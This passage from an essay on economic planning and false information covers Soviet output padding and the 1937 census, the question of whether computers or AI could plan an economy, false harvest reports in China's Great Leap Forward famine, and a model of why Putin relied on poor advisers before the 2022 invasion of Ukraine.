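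The purchasing office was best placed to expose a false delivery report, since it knew whether the goods had arrived. But it was little use to the planners as a check, because it had its own plan to meet and so gained from the lie. The same was true of the local party leaders, whose careers depended on the same totals.

These frauds could deceive even the country's leader. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, promised a huge increase, and Khrushchev believed him. Riazan slaughtered its herds, including horses, and counted some meat twice by buying it from other provinces and selling it to the state again. The scheme might have lasted longer if other provinces hadn't copied it, since they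 couldn't all buy their neighbours' meat at the same time. It ended in public scandal in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. The party's control commission then admitted that it had received warnings of false reports in agriculture and had not passed them on.

The Uzbek cotton affair was even larger. Sharof Rashidov, who led Uzbekistan until his death in 1983, promised Moscow ever bigger cotton harvests. Soviet prosecutors later concluded that officials had invented about a million of the five to six million tonnes they reported each year, and that the state had paid billions of rubles for this nonexistent cotton. Staff at textile mills in other republics took bribes to sign for cotton that never arrived. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because critics accused the prosecutors of forcing confessions.

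### How much of this was fear?

Harrison's cases of padding peak during the war, in 1952 and, highest of all, in 1960, when Stalin had been dead for seven years and managers had much less to fear. If terror caused the padding, it should have been worst when terror was worst. The targets had changed by 1960, because Khrushchev had raised them far beyond what farms could produce. Better detection might also have produced a peak, but a crackdown would normally turn up smaller and smaller offences, and the value of the average fraud rose along with the number of cases.

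Stalin's government also used fear to deter padding. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered prosecutors to stop being lenient, and courts convicted 242 of the 249 people tried in the first few months, sentencing four to death. By June 1947 the Russian justice minister was reporting that none of the new cases concerned offences committed since the decree. Managers may have stopped lying, or prosecutors may have lost interest, as they usually did after a Soviet campaign. Of the trials, 37 had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had six or more. Harrison takes this as a sign that mid-sized groups were good at avoiding detection. Such groups were much less scarce in the party cases, where 34 out of 86 involved three to five people. If he is right, managers may have learned from punishment to choose their accomplices better, but the evidence is indirect.

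The padding came mainly from impossible targets and from the fact that managers and their superiors all gained from the same false figure. Repression contributed by removing outsiders who might have exposed it. A newspaper could not send a reporter to Ovruch, and workers who complained about their managers usually suffered for it.

Fear had a more direct effect on the census of January 1937. Officials had projected a population of 186.4 million (von Geldern, *The Lost Census*), but the census counted only 162 million (*The Failure of Demographic Statistics*). Some of the gap came from a long decline in the birth rate (*The Soviet Population and the Censuses of 1937 and 1939*), but much of it came from deaths in the famine of 1932–33, which the regime had concealed. The historian Catherine Merridale, who used the census archives, describes the information as exceptionally thorough and complete.

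Stalin's government suppressed the results and arrested the organisers. Between 1937 and 1939 it executed three successive heads of the statistical office. Falsified returns helped a new census in 1939 reach 170 million people, and Stalin announced that total to a party congress before the results could have reached him. Time magazine reported that the disappearance of the earlier census and its statisticians had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength.

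Stalin's statisticians gave him an honest population count in 1937, so he was not misinformed. The damage came afterwards, when planners who needed to know how many people to feed had to work with a false total, and every surviving statistician knew the danger of reporting an accurate one.

### Did bad planning bring the Soviet Union down?

Western estimates put Soviet growth under this system at between 5 and 6% a year in the 1950s, falling to about 2% by the early 1980s. Padding doesn't explain the whole record, since Western economists tried to correct for it. The British economist Alec Nove argued in 1956 that padding might not distort growth rates at all, because managers probably cheated by about the same amount every year. Harrison's peaks count against this "law of equal cheating". If real output stands still while padding rises from 5% to 10%, the statistics show growth of 4.8%.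 But padding can't rise for ever, so it can't account for thirty years of growth.

The long boom is hard to reconcile with the view that false information was fatal, since Gosplan knew no more about local conditions in 1955 than in 1985. A follower of Hayek can reply that the early tasks of moving peasants into steel mills and copying foreign machines took little local knowledge. Making good clothes or computers takes a great deal, so the same ignorance did more harm as the economy became more complex. This argument fits the Soviet Union's strength in steel and its weakness in consumer goods.

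Other explanations of the slowdown depend less on information. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world once they allowed for investment and education. They blamed a strategy of adding more machines when there were no more spare workers to run them. Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), also stresses the end of surplus labour, along with bad investments in old factories and in Siberia. Better information might have prevented some of those investments, but it could not have provided more surplus workers from the countryside.

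Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich, who collected the accounts of Soviet insiders in *The Destruction of the Soviet Economic System* (1998), argue that the system was performing poorly but could have continued, and that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms destroyed it. A law in force from 1988 gave factories more control over their output and wages while most prices stayed fixed. Managers raised wages, and people had more money but less to buy. Also in 1988, Gorbachev dismantled most of the party departments that had made factories deliver goods to one another. The republics later began keeping tax revenue that Moscow needed. Output fell sharply only in 1990 and 1991.

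The timing supports Ellman and Kontorovich's account of the collapse. Planning still mattered, because slow growth and empty shops were Gorbachev's reasons for reforming. But he could see those problems well enough, and the regime fell while he was trying to correct them. A leader who knew or cared less about them might have left the system alone and kept it going for years.

### Computing the plan

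A planner with a powerful computer still has to obtain true figures to put into it, and some of the knowledge he needs may not exist until people trade and experiment. Many people nevertheless thought that the planners' real problem was arithmetic. Lange came to regard the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", as quoted in the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. AI has given the idea new supporters. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals.

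In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a Soviet national network, later called OGAS, to connect factories to regional computer centres and a central one in Moscow. The Cosmos Institute says that the authorities balked at the price, which it puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money without giving a source. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), puts more weight on rivalry inside the government. The finance ministry and the statistical office each resisted a project that the other might control, and individual ministries built separate systems that could not exchange data. Managers who relied on hiding reserves also had little reason to want the network.

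The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers had become fast enough to plan a whole economy. Their method repeats the steel and coal calculation until the totals settle. It is quick because each product needs few direct inputs. With 10 million products and 100 inputs each, one round takes a billion multiplications, so a computer that does a billion a second finishes twenty rounds in 20 seconds. The textbook way of solving the same equations takes on the order of 10 million cubed steps, or about 30,000 years on the same machine.

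Cockshott and Cottrell also answered Mises by proposing that planners compare products by the hours of labour that went into them, directly and through their inputs. Shops would sell goods at whatever price cleared the shelves, and planners would make more of a product if its price was above its labour content and less if it was below. Critics object that labour hours leave out the scarcity of land and oil, so two products can take equal work even though one uses far more of these resources.

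The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a gloomier result in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), because he set the computer a harder task. Cockshott and Cottrell's rounds find a plan whose parts fit together. Shalizi wanted the best of all such plans, which requires a method called linear programming. He began with Nove's estimate of 12 million Soviet products and generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the planner must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places there are 12 billion of them. The time needed grows roughly as the size of the problem to the power 3.5, so it rises by a factor of

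1,000³·⁵ ≈ 32 billion.

Thirty-two billion seconds is about a thousand years. A computer a million times faster would need nine hours. But if the plan also had to distinguish the twelve months of the year, the time would rise by another factor of 6,000, to about six years. Shalizi's calculation shows how quickly added detail increases computing time, though a planner who will accept a good plan instead of the best can avoid much of the increase. He also pointed out that a computer can't find the best plan until somebody has given values to things like coats and hospital beds, so that it can choose between them.

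Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, treat computing capacity as one of two limits on central control that AI relaxes. They model a headquarters with N local managers, for example a chain of cafés, and ask when headquarters should own everything. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ (lambda), but only at the K branches whose information headquarters can handle. A manager on her own can realise a share α (alpha) of what her effort is worth in partnership with headquarters. Central ownership is sure to be the more efficient arrangement if

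λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only ten cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by 12 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. AI reduces this limit on capacity more clearly than it reduces any of the planner's other difficulties.

### Getting true figures

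The other limit in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is that local managers know things they can't pass on. They argue that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data by reading documents, learning from cameras and sensors, and copying the habits of skilled workers. They note that a shopkeeper once knew his customers better than any distant executive, whereas Walmart's headquarters can now see what every store sells. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

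These examples come from firms that buy and sell at market prices and can go bankrupt, so Walmart doesn't have to work out what steel is worth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before modern AI, and large firms taking sales from small ones doesn't show that planners can replace markets. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb doubts that the model supports any conclusions about command economies. He adds that headquarters also has unwritten knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, and that AI might pass this to café owners, who could then do without a headquarters.

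Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say little about lying, which Soviet planners faced daily. Unlike a shop till, which records a sale whether or not the manager likes the result, Soviet factory reports came from the people they were used to judge. Machines could have provided some independent checks. Satellites can measure cotton fields, and a program that compared potato receipts with railway shipments would have found the Ovruch fraud within weeks. The farms' bank accounts would have confirmed it.

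Hidden capacity is harder to detect. A sensor can show that a loom is idle, but not how much the factory could produce if its director really tried. Soviet planners attempted to get at this through pay. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), the American economist Martin Weitzman analysed a scheme in which managers proposed their own targets. Suppose a director earns 2 rubles for each tonne in the target he proposes, gains 1 for each tonne he makes above it, and loses 3 for each tonne he falls short. If he can make 120 tonnes, then

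- a target of 100 earns him 200 + 20 = 220 rubles;
- a target of 120 earns him 240;
- a target of 140 earns him 280 − 60 = 220.

The manager does best by reporting his capacity honestly, but only if the planners don't use his answer against him. If they raise next year's requirements because he admitted to 120 tonnes, the ratchet effect returns and he will hide his capacity again. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because it arises from what the planners do with the truth. They would have to promise not to exploit what they learn, and a government that answers to nobody has trouble making such a promise believable. Better sensors wouldn't have helped the census officials of 1937 either, because their figures were already good.

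### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists and is sceptical of planning, argues that collecting existing knowledge would still not be enough. Its example is the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. Sony's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed the idea, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. People didn't discover that they wanted to carry music around until they could buy a device that let them. In 1978 a planner with perfect records of everyone's purchases and opinions would have found no sign of this demand.

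Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that AI can't get enough data to predict the behaviour of systems whose parts influence one another, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). Economies are such systems, because people change what they buy and make in response to what other people and the planner do.

The argument is weaker than it seems, because Sony couldn't predict the Walkman's success either. The market's advantage was that Morita could try the idea without persuading a ministry, customers were free to ignore it, and Sony would have borne the loss. A planner could copy some of this by giving a thousand teams, or a thousand AI systems, a budget each to try out products, then expanding production of the ones that sell. But he would have to let them act without his approval and accept that most would fail. AI could make the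 trials cheaper and more numerous, but it can't replace the customers, whose reactions are the information he needs.

How much this matters depends on what the planner wants. A reader replying to the Cosmos Institute's essay accepts that nobody will plan an entire economy, but says the essay doesn't rule out far more centralisation than exists today. A state could use AI to plan the production of everything it already knows how to make, and accept having fewer new products. The Soviet Union accepted that trade-off for decades, with far less computing power.

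## The Great Leap Forward: false harvest reports and famine

The Soviet state lost money, livestock and potatoes to the padding that Harrison studied, but in China, between 1958 and 1961, false harvest reports contributed to the deadliest famine on record. Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn a country of peasants into an industrial power within a few years. Local officials claimed harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state then collected grain based on those claims.

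### From the communes to Lushan

Officials were already afraid to disagree before the Leap began. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, received far more than he expected, and responded with the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that criticism of grain procurement, the state's compulsory purchase of grain, was among the main grounds for an accusation. In 1958 Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, confess to excessive caution.

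That year the party merged about 740,000 farm cooperatives into some 26,000 people's communes, which owned the land, directed the work and stored the harvest. Households could no longer keep or sell grain, and they ate in communal kitchens. They couldn't leave the commune either, so they depended on the grain that remained there after the state collected its share in the autumn. Meanwhile about 41 million workers, a fifth of the farm labour force, left agriculture, many of them to make iron and steel.

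In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. Other places competed to beat it, and people called the new records "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the competition up to a September claim from Guangdong of 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 45 kilograms per square metre.

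Senior leaders made some allowance for exaggeration. In November the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, told Mao that after discounting the reports he expected a national harvest of 425 million tonnes, and 375 million at the least. The true figure was about 200 million. Tan could not know how much to discount, because the exaggeration varied widely between provinces. Shandong over-reported by 308%, Sichuan by 100% and Jilin by 13%.

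The false reports of a surplus then reduced the next harvest. Mao worried about what to do with so much grain and proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Here the errors did compound, because the smaller crop gave officials a bigger failure to hide.

Officials who had announced record crops then had to deliver the grain. The state increased its collections by 40% between 1957 and 1959 while output fell by 13%, according to figures cited by He and Wu. When the grain wasn't there, officials accused peasants of hiding it, ransacked their homes and withheld their rations. The accusation was believable because villages had often under-reported their harvests in earlier years to keep more grain.

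Mao could have changed course. According to Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), in late autumn 1958 he condemned the overwork and hunger that were killing peasants, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. At a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a long letter criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports. Mao dismissed Peng and began a new, harsher campaign against "rightists", which showed officials that even a minister could be punished for complaining.

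In the autumn of 1959 the state collected more grain than the year before, even though the crop was smaller. Villages ran out of food early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. China exported about 4.2 million tonnes of grain in 1959 and 2.7 million in 1960. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders concealed the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it in October 1960. In 1961 the government cut procurement, imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain and sent millions of workers back to their villages.

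### How many people died

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010), with Judith Banister's 1987 estimate at 30 million. Demographers estimate how many people died in the famine years and subtract the number they would expect in normal times, and they disagree about both figures. Officials left many deaths out of the records, so researchers have to decide how many to add back. In a country of about 650 million people, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by about 2 million deaths over three years.

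Accounts also differ on when the famine began and ended. The Chinese government dates it from 1959 to 1961, whereas Dikötter, on the website Rorotoko, dates it from early 1958 to late 1962. Fan and colleagues count deaths above the average rate of 1955–57 and estimate about 4 million in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961, a total near the low end of the range of estimates.

### How a false report empties a county

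A hypothetical county of 100,000 people must sell a quarter of its harvest to the state and needs 1,500 tonnes of grain for seed. It normally grows 30,000 tonnes, but the harvest falls to 24,000 tonnes after some of its farmers leave to make steel. How much grain is left to eat depends on the size of the harvest that the county's leaders report.

| | Normal year | Bad year, honest report | Bad year, false report |
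|---|---|---|---|
| Real harvest (tonnes) | 30,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Reported harvest | 30,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| The state's quarter | 7,500 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Left to eat, after seed | 21,000 | 16,500 | 7,500 |
| Per person, per year | 210 kg | 165 kg | 75 kg |
| Calories per day | 2,060 | 1,620 | 740 |

The official ration for city adults who did little physical work was 165 kilograms a year, so with an honest report the county is hungry but most people live. With a false report, the state's 25% share of the reported harvest is 62.5% of the real one. If the leaders claimed four times the real harvest, as Shandong did in 1958, the state's share would be the entire crop.

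### Why fertile regions suffered more

The state's share of the national harvest was always far below 62.5%. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied 19 provinces that held 77% of the population and found that the state took 24% of the 1959 crop, up from 15% in 1957. This left an average of 2,329 calories a day for each rural person, nearly three times the estimated 804 needed to stay alive. They concluded that some places must have lost far more food than others.

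Meng and colleagues needed harvest figures that officials had not invented. They worked out how grain output depended on rainfall, temperature, soil, land and rural population in the years outside the Leap, then used the same factors to estimate the Leap harvests. Provinces that grew more grain per head had about the same death rates as others in normal times, but higher death rates during the famine. A province that grew twice as much grain per head had roughly 10% more deaths in the famine. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 rural counties, and found that good growing conditions were associated with fewer survivors among children born around the famine.

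They explain this surprising pattern by the way the government set its quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from more fertile regions. In their example, region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, and each needs 100 to survive. In one year out of five, both lose 20% of their crop. To give everyone the same amount on average, planners take 106 tonnes a year from A and 29 from B. In a bad year,

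- A has 200 − 106 = 94 tonnes and starves;
- B has 136 − 29 = 107 tonnes and survives.

A loses more grain than B because it had more to lose, but its quota stays the same.

Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths to this inflexible procurement, an estimate they describe as crude. Out-of-date figures are enough to make procurement deadly in this way, even if nobody lies. False reports make it worse by raising the harvest that planners expect.

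Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were not usually so rigid. After the floods of 1954, for example, the state cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in extra grain. Collections generally rose and fell with local harvests between 1954 and 1962, except in 1959 and 1960. They conclude that planners failed to adjust in those two years because officials had hidden the fall in output. The evidence from Meng and colleagues suggests that both sides are partly right, because the system was always somewhat inflexible but became more so when the reports were least accurate. For every kilogram by which planners overestimated a harvest, villagers kept about half a kilogram less in ordinary years and 0.7 kilograms less during the famine.

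The average amount of food available is also disputed. In He and Wu's county records, the grain left in the countryside during the famine was below 165 kilograms per person, whereas Meng and colleagues find 237 kilograms from the 1959 harvest. If the lower figure is more accurate, more of the deaths were due to an overall shortage and fewer to unequal quotas.

### Ambition and fear

Some provincial leaders took much more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) linked this to their prospects of promotion. Full members of the party's Central Committee had little chance of rising to the Politburo, but alternate members, who ranked just below them, could hope to become full members and gain much greater privileges. Kung and Chen reported that provinces governed by alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand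 people. They calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. The *American Political Science Review*, which published them, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the cutoff between the two grades. He found a difference in procurement three times as large as the average difference between the grades. This supports the original idea, though Kung also co-wrote the original article.

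He and Wu provide evidence that fear, as well as ambition, made officials exaggerate. They collected the number of people purged in 1957 from the local histories of about 1,400 counties. Officials in counties with heavier purges were more likely to report inflated harvests, and inflated them by more. An increase from 55 victims to 226 was associated with an 11-percentage-point rise in the probability that villagers were left with less than 165 kilograms of grain each, and with a rise in the famine death rate from 26 to 28 per thousand. Before 1957, the counties with heavier purges had shown no such difference.

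The effect on deaths looks small, but it reflects only differences between counties. If the purge frightened officials everywhere, even in counties with few victims, the comparison misses the effect of that shared fear. The results also depend on local histories, and censors often removed the number of victims from these.

### When honest figures are not enough

False reports can't explain the whole famine. Even with honest leaders, each person in the invented county would lose 45 kilograms of food because the harvest fell.

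*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, examines plans that fail in this way. A central government can't easily tax or direct thousands of villages that each have their own measures, boundaries and customs. It therefore tries to make society what Scott calls legible, simplifying it into categories the government can count and command, such as standard weights, permanent surnames and mapped plots.

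His first example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters measured forests by their expected timber yield and planted new ones to suit that measure, with a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second often did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and mixed species that kept the soil fertile. They had accurate timber figures but no record of what the trees needed to grow.

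In Scott's account, legibility causes the worst disasters only when planners are sure that science can replace custom, the state has the power to impose their designs, and the public is too weak to resist. China in 1958 met all of these conditions. Scott, who reviewed three books on the period for the London Review of Books, called the famine "the worst man-made calamity of modern times".

The communes made grain easier for the state to collect, because it could empty one communal depot instead of hundreds of household grain jars. But they did not make the size of the harvest any easier to know, because the leaders who reported it had their careers at stake.

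The party also ordered farmers across the country to plough deeply and plant closely. Crowded seedlings compete for light and nutrients, but close planting drew on the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species don't compete with one another. Deep ploughing can bury fertile soil under poor soil. Suppose a village has to plough to 60 centimetres and sow five times the usual seed. The farmers know that one field has only 20 centimetres of good soil over clay, but the report form has no place for this. The village leader can follow both orders and report truthfully that the work was done, and the crop still fails.

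An inspector would find no errors to correct in the leader's report, because it is missing knowledge that is spread among many people, such as a bus driver's knowledge of which stop floods. False reports also kept bad farming methods in use longer. Accurate yield reports would have shown after one season that close planting had failed, but inflated ones made it look like a great success, which gave the party reason to extend it.

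Scott's argument doesn't explain the whole fall in output either. Taking 41 million people off the farms and sowing less land would have reduced the harvest no matter how well planners understood the soil. The state also didn't need much better information to prevent another famine. It kept compulsory procurement but cut its share of the crop from a peak of nearly 30% to about 10% by 1965, which reduced the harm a false report could do. At 10%, even the false report of 60,000 tonnes would lead the state to take only 6,000 tonnes from the invented county, the same as an honest report at 25%.

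### What Mao knew

The historian Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, argues that Mao received many reports of the horror in the countryside and demanded more grain anyway. His main evidence is the minutes of a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, at which Mao told the party to collect up to a third of the grain and said, "It is better to let half of the people die". Other scholars, including Anthony Garnaut, think Mao was using a metaphor for cancelling half the planned industrial projects. The order to collect a third doesn't settle whether Mao knew people would starve, because if he still believed in a harvest of 375 million tonnes, he would have expected to leave the villages 250 million, more than the entire real crop.

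Fan and colleagues argue that the central government did not understand how severe the famine was until late 1960. They find that provincial officials, who controlled how much grain went back to hungry villages, were already returning more to the worst-hit areas in 1959. Beijing, which controlled transfers between provinces, did not favour those areas until 1961. This suggests that the provinces knew more than Beijing, but only if Beijing would have helped had it known. A leader who knew about the famine but cared more about industry could have made the same transfers. Fan and colleagues answer that Mao depended on the peasants' support and eventually reversed his policies.

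Mao's knowledge probably changed over time. Bernstein's evidence indicates that he knew by late 1958 that people were starving in some places and that political pressure on officials was partly to blame. He increased that pressure at Lushan. A few reports of grain shortages still reached Beijing in 1959, but the leadership told local officials to solve the problem themselves and accepted their assurances that they had. Mao may well not have known in the spring of 1960 that millions were dying. When he wanted to find out in late 1960, he sent his bodyguards to their home villages and asked them what they saw. He could have done the same two years earlier, so the failure was partly due to his unwillingness to find out.

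Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county data to dispute the view that the blame lies squarely with Mao and the national leadership, although he accepts that their zealotry contributed significantly to the famine. Death rates differed greatly between counties under the same national leaders, so local decisions probably mattered too.

Once the leadership acted, far fewer people died, even though there was less food. The 1960 harvest left villagers with about 221 kilograms of grain each, 16 kilograms less than the 1959 harvest, but by Fan and colleagues' count, deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961. The state could have acted sooner, because its granaries held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, enough to give 100 million people 165 kilograms each, although the cities needed some of that grain.

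Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961 and helped convince other leaders how bad the famine was. Mao faced criticism at a party conference in 1962 and lost influence to Liu for a time, but the party stayed in power. Mao removed Liu during the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

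## Russia's invasion of Ukraine: how rulers come to rely on poor advice

Mao dismissed a minister who brought him bad news. A ruler can also get bad advice without dismissing anyone, if he picks advisers who are unlikely to notice that something is wrong. This trade-off between loyalty and competence troubled Xenophon's Hiero. When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he planned for ten days of fighting, and the war continues more than four years later. The invasion prompted a new theory of how the trade-off develops over a ruler's career.

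### The ten-day plan

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the Russian plan from captured orders. The four authors present it as testimony rather than scholarship because two of them helped direct Ukraine's defence and much of their evidence is secret.

Russia planned to destroy Ukraine's air defences with missiles while its special services killed or captured Ukraine's leaders. Columns of vehicles would drive to Kyiv by road and bypass any resistance. After ten days the army would only have to clear the remaining resistance, and the FSB, Russia's security service, would run the occupation. Planners spared power stations and railways because they expected to need them. They thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, and they aimed to be ready to annex the country by August.

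FSB officers seem to have believed the plan would work. They spent the last days before the invasion arranging places to stay in Kyiv, according to The Washington Post's *Russia’s Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*. The Post's *5 things you need to know about Russia’s intelligence failures* reports that they had also lined up at least two pro-Russian governments-in-waiting. But Ukrainians fought back, and the Russian army left the Kyiv region after about five weeks.

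### Who told Putin what

Putin relied heavily on the FSB's Fifth Service, which gathers intelligence in the former Soviet countries. *IStories* (2022), Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of an investigation by the Russian outlet IStories, describes the service's officers as incompetent and says they sometimes made things up. A later study by RUSI, a British defence institute, found that Russian spies had promised their superiors a network of agents who would actively support an invasion. The Washington Post's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes the study's conclusion that overstating successes and hiding weaknesses was a systemic problem. This behaviour fits Tullock's theory of promotion-seeking officials well.

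Some of the FSB's information was probably accurate. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* analyses surveys that the FSB commissioned across Ukraine in February 2022. Only 27% of respondents trusted the president's office, and 40% said they would not defend the country. But the surveys also contained reasons for the FSB to worry. The army was trusted by 68% of respondents, and 51% thought it could repel an invasion. People in Kyiv also had much more faith in civic organizations than people elsewhere.

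These surveys measured opinion in a country where most people did not expect to be invaded. Like Ceauşescu, Putin needed to know how people would behave once they saw others resisting, and he could not learn that from any survey taken beforehand. The February surveys also came too late to prompt the invasion, because soldiers on the border had received orders in autumn 2021 to expect nine months away from their barracks.

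Very few people worked on the plan. Zabrodskyi and colleagues name those involved as the FSB, the defence minister Sergei Shoigu, the chief of the General Staff Valery Gerasimov, and parts of Putin's own administration. Even deputy heads of branches within the General Staff learned of the invasion only days before it began. Apparently no independent team checked the plan for weaknesses, and it contained no fallback. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think these omissions did more harm than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society, because nobody seems to have asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong.

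Secrecy helped the Russians achieve a 12-to-1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv, but it did not hide the planned invasion from Washington. Three months beforehand, the CIA director, William Burns, told Putin's adviser Nikolai Patrushev that the United States knew about the plans, according to an essay reposted by Geopolitic.ro (2023). By then the secrecy mainly kept the plan from Russians who might have corrected it.

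Putin did hear some doubts. Sergey Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service, told him that the services needed more time and asked for a delay, but Putin refused, according to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*. At a televised meeting on 21 February, Naryshkin suggested giving the West a last chance to negotiate, and Putin told him to speak plainly until he fell into line. The retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok also warned publicly, in a Russian military newspaper three weeks before the invasion, that Ukrainians would fight.

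### Why a ruler might choose a poor adviser

The economists Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, offer a model in which a rational ruler surrounds himself with people who give bad advice. Each time an opponent challenges him, four things happen:

1. The ruler is vulnerable with probability q and safe otherwise, but he can't tell which.
2. He has an adviser of precision θ (theta), which is the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly. It lies between one half, no better than tossing a coin, and one, which means the adviser is always right.
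3. The adviser sees a sign of danger or of safety. He also learns what the opponent would give him after a takeover, and then reports to the ruler.
4. If the adviser reports danger, the ruler takes a costly precaution. He falls only if he is vulnerable and has not taken it.

An adviser betrays the ruler by reporting safety after seeing danger. If the ruler falls, the adviser collects a reward R from the new one. If the ruler survives, he discovers the lie and imposes a punishment π. An honest adviser earns a wage w if the ruler survives.

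Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in 30 of 100 challenges and the adviser's precision is 0.9. The adviser sees the danger in 27 of those 30 cases, but also mistakenly sees danger in 7 of the 70 safe ones. When he sees danger, he can therefore be 79% sure (27/34) that the ruler is vulnerable. An adviser with a precision of 0.6 sees 18 real dangers and 28 false ones, so he can be only 39% sure (18/46).

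Let the wage be 1, the punishment 3 and the reward 5. After a warning sign, betrayal is worth

- 0.794 × 5 − 0.206 × 3 = 3.35 to the able adviser;
- 0.391 × 5 − 0.609 × 3 = 0.13 to the dull one.

Honesty is worth 1, so the able adviser lies and the dull one tells the truth. The dull adviser is no more honourable, but he is too unsure of his own judgement to risk the punishment. In general an adviser betrays the ruler if the reward exceeds

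w + (1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ) × (w + π).

With these numbers the threshold is about 2.0 for the able adviser and 7.2 for the dull one.

The ruler doesn't know what reward his adviser will be offered. Suppose 70% of possible rewards are above 2.0 and 5% are above 7.2. The table shows what happens in 100 challenges.

| | Able adviser (0.9) | Dull adviser (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler falls because the adviser lied | 18.9 | 0.9 |
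| Ruler falls because the adviser missed the danger | 3 | 12 |
| Ruler takes a precaution he needed | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| Ruler takes a precaution he didn't need | 2.1 | 26.6 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 24 | 39.5 |

A ruler with a dull adviser makes more mistakes than one with an able adviser, but he loses power less often (12.9 times per 100 challenges instead of 21.9). His choice of adviser therefore depends on how bad it would be to lose power. If losing power is 3.5 times as bad as taking one precaution, his expected loss per challenge is 0.219 × 3.5 + 0.102 = 0.87 with the able adviser and 0.129 × 3.5 + 0.437 = 0.89 with the dull one, so he picks the able one. If losing power is 4 times as bad, the expected losses are 0.98 and 0.95, so he picks the dull one.

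### How repression raises the stakes

In the model, losing power is worse for a ruler who has executed a defeated rival. He faces fewer challenges for a while, but whoever overthrows him has good reason to kill him, because he would probably kill again if he returned. He also has no reputation left to protect, so he executes every later rival. Each execution may bring a quiet period, and he keeps choosing safe, dull advisers.

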